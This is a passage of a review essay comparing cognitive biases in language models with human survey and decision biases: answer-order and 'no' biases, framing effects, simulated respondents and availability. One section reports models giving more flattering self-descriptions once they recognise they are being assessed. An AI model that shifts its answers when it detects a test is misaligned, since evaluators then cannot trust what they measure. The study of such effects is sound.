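Every model had a substantial bias toward answering "A", and many of the smaller ones chose the same letter almost regardless of the question. The bias remained when "A" was no longer the first option, so the models were favoring the letter itself. Human primacy comes from how much thought people give the first option, not from the letter beside it.

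Averaging over all orders of the answer options cancels the model's bias toward certain letters and should leave its real answer. For models with only pretraining, the averaged answers were close to an even split on most questions. This was true even of a census question that almost everyone answers "no", which asks whether the person has given birth in the past 12 months. The answers of instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but tuning tended to bring them closer to the census only in models with more than 70 billion parameters.

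Reading off the first letter can misrepresent what a model would have written, the same weakness that affected probability scoring on benchmarks. But order and labels also matter when models write their answers. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that renaming two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' moral judgements. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral preferences do not hold.

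The best evidence for a human-like order effect comes from Rupprecht and colleagues. When they reversed the answer scale, all nine models became more likely to choose the option that now came last. Llama-3.1-8B chose one option more than 20 times as often after it moved from first place to last. Rupprecht and colleagues compare this to the recency effect in people who hear the options read aloud.

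The comparison has two problems. First, the models received written text, and people who read a list usually favour its beginning. A model processes text in order, as a listener does, but the first option remains in its context and nothing interrupts the processing of it. Second, reversing the scale also changed the numbers beside the answers, so that "very important" went from 1 to 5. A preference for high numbers would have produced the same result as a preference for the last position.

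Newer models differ in whether they favour the first or the last option. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on moral dilemmas. In yes-no questions, both Google models leaned towards the option printed first, while every sizeable position effect in the Claude models favoured the last. When the options had other labels, the same model could lean the other way.

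The evidence on middle and "don't know" options is more mixed. In the World Values Survey experiment, the larger models moved towards the centre when a middle option was available, as people do. Some smaller models moved weakly towards the centre when the "don't know" option was missing, which looks like opinion floating, but the two largest barely moved.

### Yes and no

Acquiescence is people's tendency to answer "yes". Braun looked for it in five models, using 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. Each question appeared in a neutral form with two named options (is this clause "valid" or "void"?), as a yes-no question, and as a request to agree or disagree. In English, the yes-no form produced between 31% and 203% more answers for the second option, now "no", than the neutral form did. Braun concluded that models lean towards the word "no" in English,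 whether it means agreement or disagreement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

The English counts are weaker evidence of a lean towards "no" than this suggests. Someone who answers coherently says "yes" to exactly one of "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Coherent answers to all 3,394 English items would therefore include 3,394 "yes" answers across the two forms.

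| Model | "Yes" to "agree" | "Yes" to "disagree" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 4,283 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 4,076 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 4,346 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 4,414 |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 3,335 |

Four of the five models said "yes" too often by this standard, and GPT-4o was almost balanced. Braun's conclusion is based on a comparison with the neutral form, which always listed the options in the same order. Part of the apparent move towards "no" may have occurred because the models favoured the first option in the neutral form. The models were inconsistent, but these data don't establish a general tendency to say "no".

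The evidence for a "no" bias is stronger in moral dilemmas, where *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models directly with people. In the first of its four experiments, described in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to permit medically assisted suicide. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, exaggerating a human tendency called omission bias.

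The second experiment, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas so that choosing the same course of action sometimes meant answering "yes" and sometimes "no". The models tended to answer "no" either way, while people's choices of action stayed relatively stable. The third experiment found the same difference with everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheung and colleagues reported that GPT-4o was an exception to the "no" bias.

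Hasan and colleagues found that some models leaned heavily towards answering "yes" and others towards "no". They tested 29 models on 14,320 short inference problems, such as whether "Savir is probably going to be at the party" implies that Savir might be there. They scored each model by the lower of two accuracies, one on questions whose right answer was "yes" and the other on questions whose right answer was "no". A model that always answers "yes" gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its score is 0%. Only nine of the 29 models beat chance on this measure.

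### What a "no" bias consists of

A model may answer "no" because it favours the word itself, the place where the word is printed, or the act of rejecting what the question proposes. Huang separated these explanations using 20 moral dilemmas and about 1.35 million answers.

Each comparison uses a pair of questions about the same course of action, such as "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports the action when "yes" expresses support, and p₋ the probability that it supports the action when "no" does. Then

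z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋

Here z measures the opinion and b measures the bias. In an invented example, a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" 30% of the time and "no" to "Do you oppose?" 90% of the time. Then z is 0.2, which indicates slight support, and b is −0.6, which indicates a strong lean towards "no".

Huang measured b with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first. Half the sum of the two values gives the effect of the word, and half the difference gives the effect of its position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off, b was −0.91 with "yes" first, close to the extreme of −1. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21. When neutral labels such as "A" and "B" replaced the words, the model showed no clear preference for rejecting the proposal (+0.04, with an interval that included zero), so most of its tendency to answer "no"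 did not reflect disapproval.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna had the opposite profile. With reasoning off, its overall yes-no bias was −0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so an ordinary test with reversed questions would have found no bias. But with neutral labels, it favoured the affirmative verdict by +0.42, whichever letter stood for it. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a similar preference of about +0.3. This is closer to human acquiescence than anything in the earlier studies, because the models tend to endorse the proposal and this tendency doesn't depend on the word "yes". However, it appears in only some models, and Huang cautions against equating it with a wish to please the user, since the questions don't include the user's opinion.

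All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one component that differed from zero at the 95% level. With so many components per model, chance would produce some of these differences, but not effects as large as −0.70 or +0.42.

### Making a good impression

People also tend to give answers that others approve of, and models resemble them more closely in this bias, called social desirability bias. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes, with a new session for each batch. When GPT-4 received 20 questions at a time instead of one, its scores rose for extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and fell for neuroticism. The average shift was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. Llama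 3 shifted by 0.98 when the batch grew from one question to ten.

Larger batches make it easier for a model to tell that the questions come from a personality test. Five random items were enough for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 to identify the source more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test shifted its answers about as much as a batch of five did, even when it received only one question. The shift therefore doesn't require a model to keep its later answers consistent with flattering earlier ones in the same batch. Acquiescence can't explain the whole effect, because a smaller shift of 0.54 standard deviations remained when agreeing with every item would have produced an undesirable profile.

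Like people, models describe themselves more favourably when there are signs that they are being assessed. The cause is less clear in models. People have reputations to protect, while a model may have learned from questionnaires and advice in its training text which answers are assessed favourably, or learned from human ratings to sound agreeable. Salecha and colleagues leave the role of training open. Krosnick notes that some errors long attributed to social desirability seem to have other causes, so the effect in people may also be smaller than researchers once thought.

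### Do the same conditions make the effects stronger?

If models took shortcuts as people do, wording should affect them most when they are uncertain and least when they put in effort. Tjuatja and colleagues found little connection between a model's uncertainty about a question and its susceptibility to the five biases. They contrasted this with people, but Krosnick and Schuman reported in 1988 that people with weak or uncertain attitudes were mostly no more susceptible to wording than others, though the offer of a middle option did affect them more.

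Huang's results do show a connection. Each model first rated the two courses of action in every dilemma on a scale, and the difference between the ratings gave its stance θ, from −1 to 1. The yes-no biases were large where θ was near zero and almost vanished where the model clearly favoured one side. A simple formula fits this pattern:

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, m is the push from the form of the question, and s sets how gradually the answer changes with the stance θ. With m = 0.2 and s = 0.2, the two probabilities at θ = 0 are 0.73 and 0.27, a gap of 0.46. At θ = 0.8 they are 0.99 and 0.95, a gap of only 0.04. People may well behave like this too, but so would a kitchen scale with a sticky needle used to sort parcels at a fixed weight. A small push matters only near the dividing line, so this similarity is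 weak evidence of a shared cause.

Written reasoning is the closest thing a model has to effort, and it reduces some of the biases. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.5's yes-no bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.21, and GPT-5.6-Luna's preference for affirmative answers fell from +0.42 to +0.22. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the effect of position but not the effect of the word. Even with reasoning switched on, a model may not write any. At its low setting, Sonnet 4.6 wrote none on 96.5% of the questions.

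Longer answer scales made most models in the World Values Survey experiment less stable, much as longer lists make people more likely to choose the early options. Model size is a rough counterpart to the schooling and vocabulary that make people less prone to such effects, but it has no consistent effect in models. Larger models in that experiment were more stable overall but shifted more reliably towards the middle option. Among the newer models Huang tested, neither size nor release date predicted the biases.

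### Where the model biases come from

People satisfice to save effort. A model that must answer with one letter does essentially the same amount of computation for a hard question as for an easy one, so satisficing would save it none. The human explanation therefore can't apply to such answers unless it is modified.

The evidence on training suggests that these biases have at least two origins. The preference for "A" was about as strong in models with only pretraining as in instruction-tuned ones, so it probably comes from the text they learned to predict. The "no" bias in moral dilemmas seems to come from chatbot tuning. In their fourth experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot had strong omission and yes-no biases, while the version with only pretraining did not. Neither did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology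 experiments. If the "no" bias came from imitating human writing, the pretrained version should have had it too. Maier told Dolan that efforts to make the model behave well had caused it. The experiment covered only one model family and didn't identify which part of the tuning was responsible.

On this evidence, the effects of answer order, labels and yes-no wording match those in people in direction only for some models, and they do not match in limits or cause. Social desirability bias matches in direction and in one factor that changes its strength, but its cause is unsettled.

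### Models in place of survey respondents

Because interviews are expensive, researchers have begun to use models as substitutes for people in surveys, usually by describing a person in the prompt and asking for that person's answer. Rupprecht and colleagues note that earlier studies reproduced average public opinion on political topics this way, though the answers varied less than those of real samples. The response biases make such results hard to interpret, because the majority in a simulated poll may depend on which answer was labeled "A".

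An apparent match between a model and a group of people can also be an artefact. If a model's answers split evenly after shuffling, it will look closest to whichever group is most evenly divided on the question. Suppose that 55% of one group and 90% of another say "yes". The model is 5 points from the first group and 40 from the second, so a researcher might conclude that it shares the first group's views. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this effect explained much of the apparent agreement between models and particular groups, including in surveys that earlier studies had used.

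Using models to test a questionnaire before it goes to people is also risky. Such a test is meant to find wordings that will distort human answers, but a model that reacts to a typo and not to the difference between "forbid" and "allow" would raise false alarms and miss wording that does distort them.

Shuffling the options and asking each question in both directions avoids some of the distortion. It cancels the effects of position and of particular words, but not a preference for the affirmative verdict. Huang's more thorough remedy was to let models state their decision in their own words and have a second model record which side they took. The models took a side in 97.5% of the answers, and two recording models from different companies agreed on 99.3% of them. In surveys of people, several studies also found open questions more reliable and valid than lists of options, according to Krosnick,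 who says researchers gave up open questions in the 1940s largely because of their cost.

But free text does not make a model representative of anyone. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) studied how answers to different questions are linked. For example, people who support one policy often oppose another. They simulated ten groups, such as Germans, conservatives and women, on 193 questions from the World Values Survey. One method described the group in the prompt to Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft. The other used versions of a model, each trained on posts from Reddit forums for one group. The trained versions came closer to people's answers on single questions, while the descriptions did slightly better on the links between questions. Neither method reproduced the human pattern of links, so a simulated sample could match the level of support for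 each of two policies and still be wrong about whether the same people support both.

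## Why do models show framing effects?

The framing effect is a change of choice when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains. Arithmetic can show that the two descriptions are equivalent. This seems to avoid the difficulty with "forbid" and "not allow", which may not mean the same thing. Many models show the effect, some more strongly than people do, while others hardly show it.

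### The disease problem

In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that an unusual disease was about to kill 600 people and that two programmes could fight it. One group read about the programmes in terms of lives saved, and another in terms of deaths.

| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will | 72% |
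| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 will | 22% |

Saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, so the two sure options are the same. The two gambles are also the same, and on average they save 1/3 × 600 = 200 people. Either programme is a reasonable choice, but a person's preference should not change with the wording. The gap of 50 points implies that at least about half of the students would have chosen differently if they had read the other version.

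Tversky and Kahneman explained the switch with prospect theory, which they had published two years earlier. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life counts for a little less than the one before. For illustration, let the value of saving n lives be √n and the value of losing them −√n. Leaving out the theory's adjustments to probabilities, the options are worth:

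Lives saved: √200 ≈ 14.1 for the sure option and 1/3 × √600 ≈ 8.2 for the gamble

Deaths: −√400 = −20 for the sure option and −2/3 × √600 ≈ −16.3 for the gamble

The sure option therefore looks better in the first wording and the gamble in the second. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, isn't needed for this result, because it would multiply both figures for deaths by the same factor and leave their order unchanged.

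One of the rival accounts is the fuzzy-trace theory of Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, which holds that people mostly ignore the numbers and compare the gist of the options. They choose to save some people rather than risk saving none, but when the same options are described as deaths, they gamble on nobody dying rather than accept that some people will. Reyna and Brainerd found that the effect disappeared when the gamble's description omitted the outcome in which nobody was saved or nobody died.

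On another account, people are not being inconsistent. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and numbers in ordinary speech often set a minimum. Someone with 30 dollars can say yes when asked whether they have 20. If readers take the sentence to mean "at least 200", the sure option is better than the gamble, and if they take "400 will die" to mean "at least 400", it is worse. In 1995, Anton Kühberger found that the effect vanished when the sure option also mentioned the remaining people. David Mandel reported in 2014 that writing "exactly 200" removed it too, but two years later Reyna and colleagues found that it persisted after they had cleared up the ambiguity. A model that reads the numbers as minimums would not be making a mistake either.

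### How large is the effect in models?

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the disease problem. Its scenarios involved 600 people in an outbreak, a $600,000 reserve fund, 600 pieces of equipment in a storm and 600 hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option always kept a third of what was at stake, while the gamble kept everything or nothing. Each scenario had a gain version and a loss version. In some runs, the model could first open some of seven information cards about cost, timing, the worst case and so on, with a limit of two, three or four cards. The six models made 11,519 choices in all.

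The table shows how many percentage points more often each model took the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

Without cards, the wording tended to shift every model's choices in the same direction as people's. With cards, the gaps between the two wordings were smaller, but these are harder to interpret. Most cards gave reasons against the gamble, so a model that opened them may have moved to the safe option without becoming less sensitive to the wording. The cards also described the outcomes both as kept and as lost.

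Chandramouli and Gernand gave the same cards to 198 students. With at most one card open, students took the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. But the students always saw the outbreak and the fund first, framed as gains, and then the storm and the wildfire, framed as losses, so the topics or the order could explain the difference. We can't tell from these figures whether framing affects models more or less than it affects people.

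In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested advice instead of gambles. They prepared 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes in which someone has to decide whether to act. One prompt might mention an 80% chance of success (gain wording), and its counterpart a 20% chance of not succeeding (loss wording). Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The wording changed the answer in 32.4% of comparisons, but switched it between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. In a follow-up with three of the models, repeating an identical prompt changed the answer about 7% of the time, so random variation explains only a small part of the effect.

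*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested far more models, and its experiment had less to do with gains and losses. The 82 models gave 3,280 responses to an imaginary vote between options A and B. In one wording, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half of all people choose B. In the other, those who choose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. Models chose B in 4.3% of responses to the first wording and 68.8% to the second.

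The two wordings aren't perfectly equivalent, although Wang and Zhang treat them as logically the same. Only the first states outright that A is safe, and the second gives no outcome for a tie. One version also draws attention to the individual's survival and the other to everybody's. The experiment shows that emphasis can dominate a model's choice, but not that models treat gains and losses as people do. Across model families, the shift ranged from 10 points for DeepSeek to 100 for Mistral.

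### Reasoning models mostly escape the effect

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on pairs of gambles that resembled the classic ones without copying them. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually chose the option with the higher expected payoff, and wording the options as gains or losses made little difference to their choices. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were highly sensitive to the wording, more so than the people in the study.

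Training in mathematical reasoning seems to separate the reasoning models from the conversational ones. When Ge and colleagues compared versions of the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary version grouped with the conversational models and the mathematical version with the reasoning models. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, saw a similar difference in a test of 45 models. Llama 3.1 8B avoided the biased answer on about 42% of their framing questions, compared with about 71% for a related model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

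Calculation probably reduces framing effects because it removes the difference between the prompts. Once a model has written that 400 deaths out of 600 leave 200 survivors, its context contains both descriptions, regardless of which one the prompt used. However, Ge and colleagues found that asking models for a one-sentence justification usually brought them closer to the highest expected payoff than asking for a mathematical one.

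Reasoning models learn from much the same human writing as conversational models, so exposure to that writing doesn't make a framing effect inevitable, even if the effect comes from it. A result from a conversational model may be weak evidence about a reasoning model from the same company.

Reasoning doesn't always prevent framing effects, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models that framing barely affected in the gambles, changed its advice in 32.6% of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons. The gambles included every payoff and probability, so a model could choose by calculation. No formula determines whether someone with a 40% chance of winning a legal dispute should pursue it, so the wording can have more influence on the advice.

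Ge and colleagues also changed how their participants learned about the gambles. Instead of a stated probability, some saw a list of past results, such as 15 payments of $100 and five of $0. The lists made people more rational, in that they chose the option with the higher expected payoff more consistently, but all the leading models chose it less often. For risky choice in general, the resemblance therefore fails the test of same moderators.

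### Do models copy the bias from human text?

Models learn from text that contains many examples of people making choices influenced by framing and arguing for those choices. If models pick up the bias from this text, it should already be present after pretraining, and later tuning on different instructions shouldn't change it much.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this by swapping the tuning data of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Each model had an associated collection of instructions with answers, and they tuned each model separately on its own collection and on the other model's. Because chance affects tuning, they ran every combination three times, which gave 12 tuned models. They tested each of these for 32 biases, including the framing effect. Each test compared answers to a neutral prompt with answers to a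 prompt designed to trigger the bias, and produced a score between −1 and 1.

If the instructions were the main source of the biases, models tuned on the same collection should have had similar scores. In fact, models resembled each other more when they shared their pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between the points:

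| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Chance | 1.25 | 1.27 |

The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned, but models with the same pretraining were only about 11% closer to each other than to the rest.

Tuning also greatly affected how strong a bias became. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, T5's score rose from −0.03 to 0.50 with its original tuning, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32. After the swap, most models built on T5 still had positive scores and most built on OLMo still had negative ones. Pretraining seems to have set the direction of the bias, which became visible only with tuning.

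This supports the idea that biases come from pretraining, but not necessarily the idea that models copy them from people. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in the text they learned from, and any of these differences could have produced the grouping. Training the same network on different texts would show whether the text was responsible, but Itzhak and colleagues considered this too expensive. Their result also describes 32 biases together, so it can't establish the origin of any single one. At least one bias seems to have a different origin, since the tendency to answer "no" in moral dilemmas appeared in Llama 3.1 only after chatbot tuning.

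### Do models recognise the experiment?

The disease problem is so famous that a model might recognise it and reproduce the published results, much as an actor follows a script.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and varied two things to separate recognition of the experiment from a standing bias. The prompt either named the psychological effect under study or presented the problem as a routine task. The problem was either the textbook version or a new one with the same structure, about failures in a fictional logistics system. The table gives the share of choices for the certain option under gain wording minus the share under loss wording. Bose puts this difference at about 0.50 for humans.

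| Content | Effect not named | Effect named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook disease problem | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| New content | 0.02 | 0.79 |

When the prompt didn't name the effect, the model chose the sure option almost every time under both gain and loss wording, even in the textbook problem, so familiar text alone was not enough to trigger the effect. When the prompt named the effect, the model chose the sure option in the textbook problem 99% of the time under gain wording and 38% under loss wording. If the model had only been reciting the published percentages, the effect should have been larger for the original problem than for the new content, but it was smaller. Bose suggests that the model may have learned what a framing experiment is supposed to show and answered accordingly.

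Another result supports the comparison with an actor. When the prompt also included one sentence describing the model as skeptical and independent-minded, the framing effect in the named textbook problem reversed, to −0.32.

These results come from one model and one scenario for each kind of content. Because gpt-oss-120B is a reasoning model, its lack of response to unlabelled framing also fits the findings of Ge and colleagues. Conversational models can show framing effects without the label. Chandramouli and Gernand's prompts never named the effect, yet the gaps reached 79 points.

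Recognition of the published problem may still contribute to framing effects in conversational models, because those scenarios kept its famous numbers, 200, 400 and 600. With cards available, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o took the safe option at least 96.7% of the time in every scenario except the outbreak in which 400 people "will die for certain". There they took it only 73% and 66% of the time, respectively. That scenario is the closest to the published problem, but it is also the only one that mentions deaths, and Chandramouli and Gernand did not test whether the resemblance or the mention of deaths mattered.

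Warning a model about a bias can make its answers more biased. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models a summary of prospect theory and told them to avoid the mistakes it describes. On three questions related to the theory, rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like answers rose by about 20%. Bini and colleagues suspect that the summary gave the models too much information. But long instructions for calculating expected utility merely failed to help, so the summary's content may have done more harm than its length.

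### Can language alone carry the effect?

The GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and people who read the same prompts both rated an item as more effective when the prompt presented its features positively than when the prompt gave the equivalent statistics negatively. Psychologists usually attribute such effects in people to loss aversion and a tendency to save effort, but ChatGPT has neither. Some researchers therefore suggest that language is rich enough to produce the effect by itself, and that it may contribute to the effect in people too.

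Chandramouli and Gernand note that this tested *attribute framing*, in which one thing is described favourably or unfavourably. The disease problem instead involves a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, and the two kinds of framing may have different causes.

The argument shows that a system can produce the pattern without human emotions. Emotions may still play a role in people, because the same behaviour can have different causes. They may also be why the pattern appears in language, because the people who wrote the training text had emotions and their choices may have left the pattern there.

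There is some direct evidence that the words matter. If "success" pulls the answer one way and "not succeeding" the other, including both in the prompt should cancel most of the effect. When Zhang and colleagues stated both probabilities in every prompt, the share of answers that changed with the framing fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of random variation. When the prompt instead told the models to work out both probabilities themselves, 22.8% of answers still changed.

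People respond to a similar remedy, as Kühberger found when he completed the description of the sure option. This is the best evidence that the same factors change the size of the framing effect in people and models, although one experiment concerned gambles and the other advice. It doesn't settle the cause, because stating both sides balances the tone of the words and also removes any doubt about the outcomes that the shorter version leaves out.

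Models and people may also respond to wording for the same reason. A surgeon who favours an operation is more likely to quote its survival rate than its death rate, so the choice of words is a clue to what the surgeon thinks. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie showed in 2006 that speakers' choice between equivalent descriptions conveys this kind of information and that listeners use it. A network trained to predict text could likewise learn that a survival rate tends to precede a recommendation. On this view, the model would have learned a sensible habit of human conversation and applied it where the wording was arbitrary, so it would be misleading to ask whether the effect comes from human bias or from language. Testing this would require changing how often such phrases precede a recommendation in the training text.

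### What a bias percentage shows

Some studies test models for many biases at once. Knipper and colleagues wrote 220 scenarios with psychologists, varied the details and collected more than 2.8 million responses from 45 models. Averaged across eight biases, the share of "bias-consistent" answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for a very small version of Qwen2.5.

Such figures are useful for comparing models on the same questions. To interpret them as amounts of bias, one would need to know how often an unbiased but confused model would give the same answers. In one example from the study, people start laughing as you enter a room, and you must decide whether this is good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so a model that picked at random would look biased two times out of three. The smallest Llama model gave biased answers to 79% of the questions of this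 type, only 12 percentage points above the 67% expected from random choice. Itzhak and colleagues avoided much of this problem by subtracting the answers to a neutral prompt.

A "biased" answer isn't always a mistake, either. Another example offers a sure 100 coins or a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 50 = 150 coins on average, so the study counts choosing the sure 100 as biased. But a cautious person can prefer the sure 100 without violating expected utility theory. The framing example offers a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon is better, since 100 − 11 = 89, but a model could miss this because it is bad at arithmetic. This may partly explain why reasoning models did well on the framing questions.

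Bini and colleagues put 16 classic questions to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024, 100 times each, and compared their answers with those that most people give. One question restates the disease problem in terms of money. In the first choice, you receive $1,000 and choose between a sure gain of $500 and a coin toss for a gain of $1,000 or nothing. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and a coin toss for a loss of $1,000 or nothing. In both cases, the sure option leaves you with $1,500 and the coin toss with $1,000 or $2,000.

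GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure gain and gambled on the loss in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B chose the sure option for both the gain and the loss in all 100. Bini and colleagues classify the first pattern as human-like because most people choose this way. When Kahneman and Tversky first published the problem in 1979, 84% of people took the sure gain and 69% gambled on the loss. A model that always gives the majority's answer therefore matches the typical person but doesn't reproduce the variation in people's answers.

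Of the twelve models, the newer and larger ones gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, such as this one, and more rational answers to questions about beliefs, such as estimates of probability. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human ratings explains the change in preferences, and that more data and computing power explain the better beliefs. Both trends may also arise because newer and larger models remember more of what textbooks say, which is usually what people prefer for questions about preferences and the correct answer for questions about beliefs. The trend in preferences doesn't extend to the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested later, which were less human-like than the conversational ones.

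Comparisons with experts also need care. In *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence* (*NEJM AI*, 2024), Wang and Redelmeier used clinical cases to test GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro for ten biases. The models answered as 500 imaginary clinicians with different specialties and experience. GPT-4 recommended surgery for lung cancer in 75% of its answers when the case gave survival statistics and in 12% when it gave mortality statistics. In *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, Petrova (2025) compares this 63-point gap with a 34-point gap among doctors in earlier research.

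GPT-4's answers clearly depended on the framing of this case. It is much less certain that the model is nearly twice as biased as doctors, because the doctors did not answer alongside it under the same conditions. The 500 clinicians were also simulated by one model given 500 descriptions, and none of their characteristics made a significant difference to the biases. The many runs give a precise estimate for one case and one pair of wordings, but another pair might give a different result. In Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios, paraphrasing alone changed one model's framing gap by 50 points. The choice of model mattered just as much in the lung cancer case, where Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no framing effect.

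## Is a model's fallback to frequent answers the availability heuristic?

When a model answers "America" but the right answer is a more obscure place, Schneier and Sanders suggest that it may be giving "the first thing that comes to mind" instead of reasoning. The availability heuristic is narrower, because it is a way of judging how frequent or likely something is, and answering a question about a place doesn't require that judgement.

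### Judging frequency by ease of recall

Tversky and Kahneman's *Availability* (1973) starts from the old observation that repetition strengthens associations, so people recall examples of common things faster and in greater numbers than examples of rare things. People who use the availability heuristic reason in reverse, from easy recall to high frequency. Someone who wants to know the divorce rate in a town, for example, thinks of acquaintances who have divorced and judges divorce to be common if they come to mind easily. This usually works, but it fails when something other than frequency, such as fame, makes the examples easy to recall.

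In their best-known study, Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether the letters K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. Of 152 people, 105 chose first place for most of the letters, and the median estimate was that first place was twice as common. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people finding it easier to think of words by their first letter. In another version, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

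In a second study, people heard a recording of 39 names. Some heard 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others heard the reverse. One group wrote down the names they could remember, on average 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Another group judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of these 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. The study shows that fame can affect this judgement when the true numbers are almost equal, but it doesn't show that fame can hide a large difference.

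Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998) raise a serious objection to the letter study in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*. They note that 12 of the 20 English consonants are more common as the first letter of a word than as the third, but the five that Tversky and Kahneman used were all exceptions. Someone who knew the general pattern but not the exceptions would get all five wrong without recalling any words.

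Sedlmeier and colleagues therefore tested 13 letters in German, including vowels, and compared first place with second. They also measured how many words people could produce with each letter in each place, and how quickly. People did not produce more words, or produce them faster, with any letter in second place than in first, not even C, which comes second about 90% of the time. If people had relied on ease of recall, they should have misjudged such letters. Instead, their judgements generally followed the real proportions, although they overestimated the low ones and underestimated the high ones.

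The original error is robust. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful replication from 2016 with about 2,900 participants and an effect of half a standard deviation. But a general belief about consonants would also lead to this error, so the replication doesn't establish that ease of recall causes it.

### The feeling of ease and the examples themselves

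The study of famous names also doesn't show whether people judged by how easily the famous names came to mind or by how many of them they recalled. *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (Schwarz, Bless and colleagues, 1990) describes an experiment designed so that the two explanations predict opposite results.

Forty students were each asked to describe either six or twelve examples of their own behavior, all assertive or all unassertive. Pretests had shown that most people could easily find eight or nine examples but struggled to find more than ten. The students then rated their own assertiveness on scales from 1 to 10, with 10 the most assertive.

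| Examples requested | Assertive behaviour | Unassertive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| 12 | 5.2 | 6.2 |

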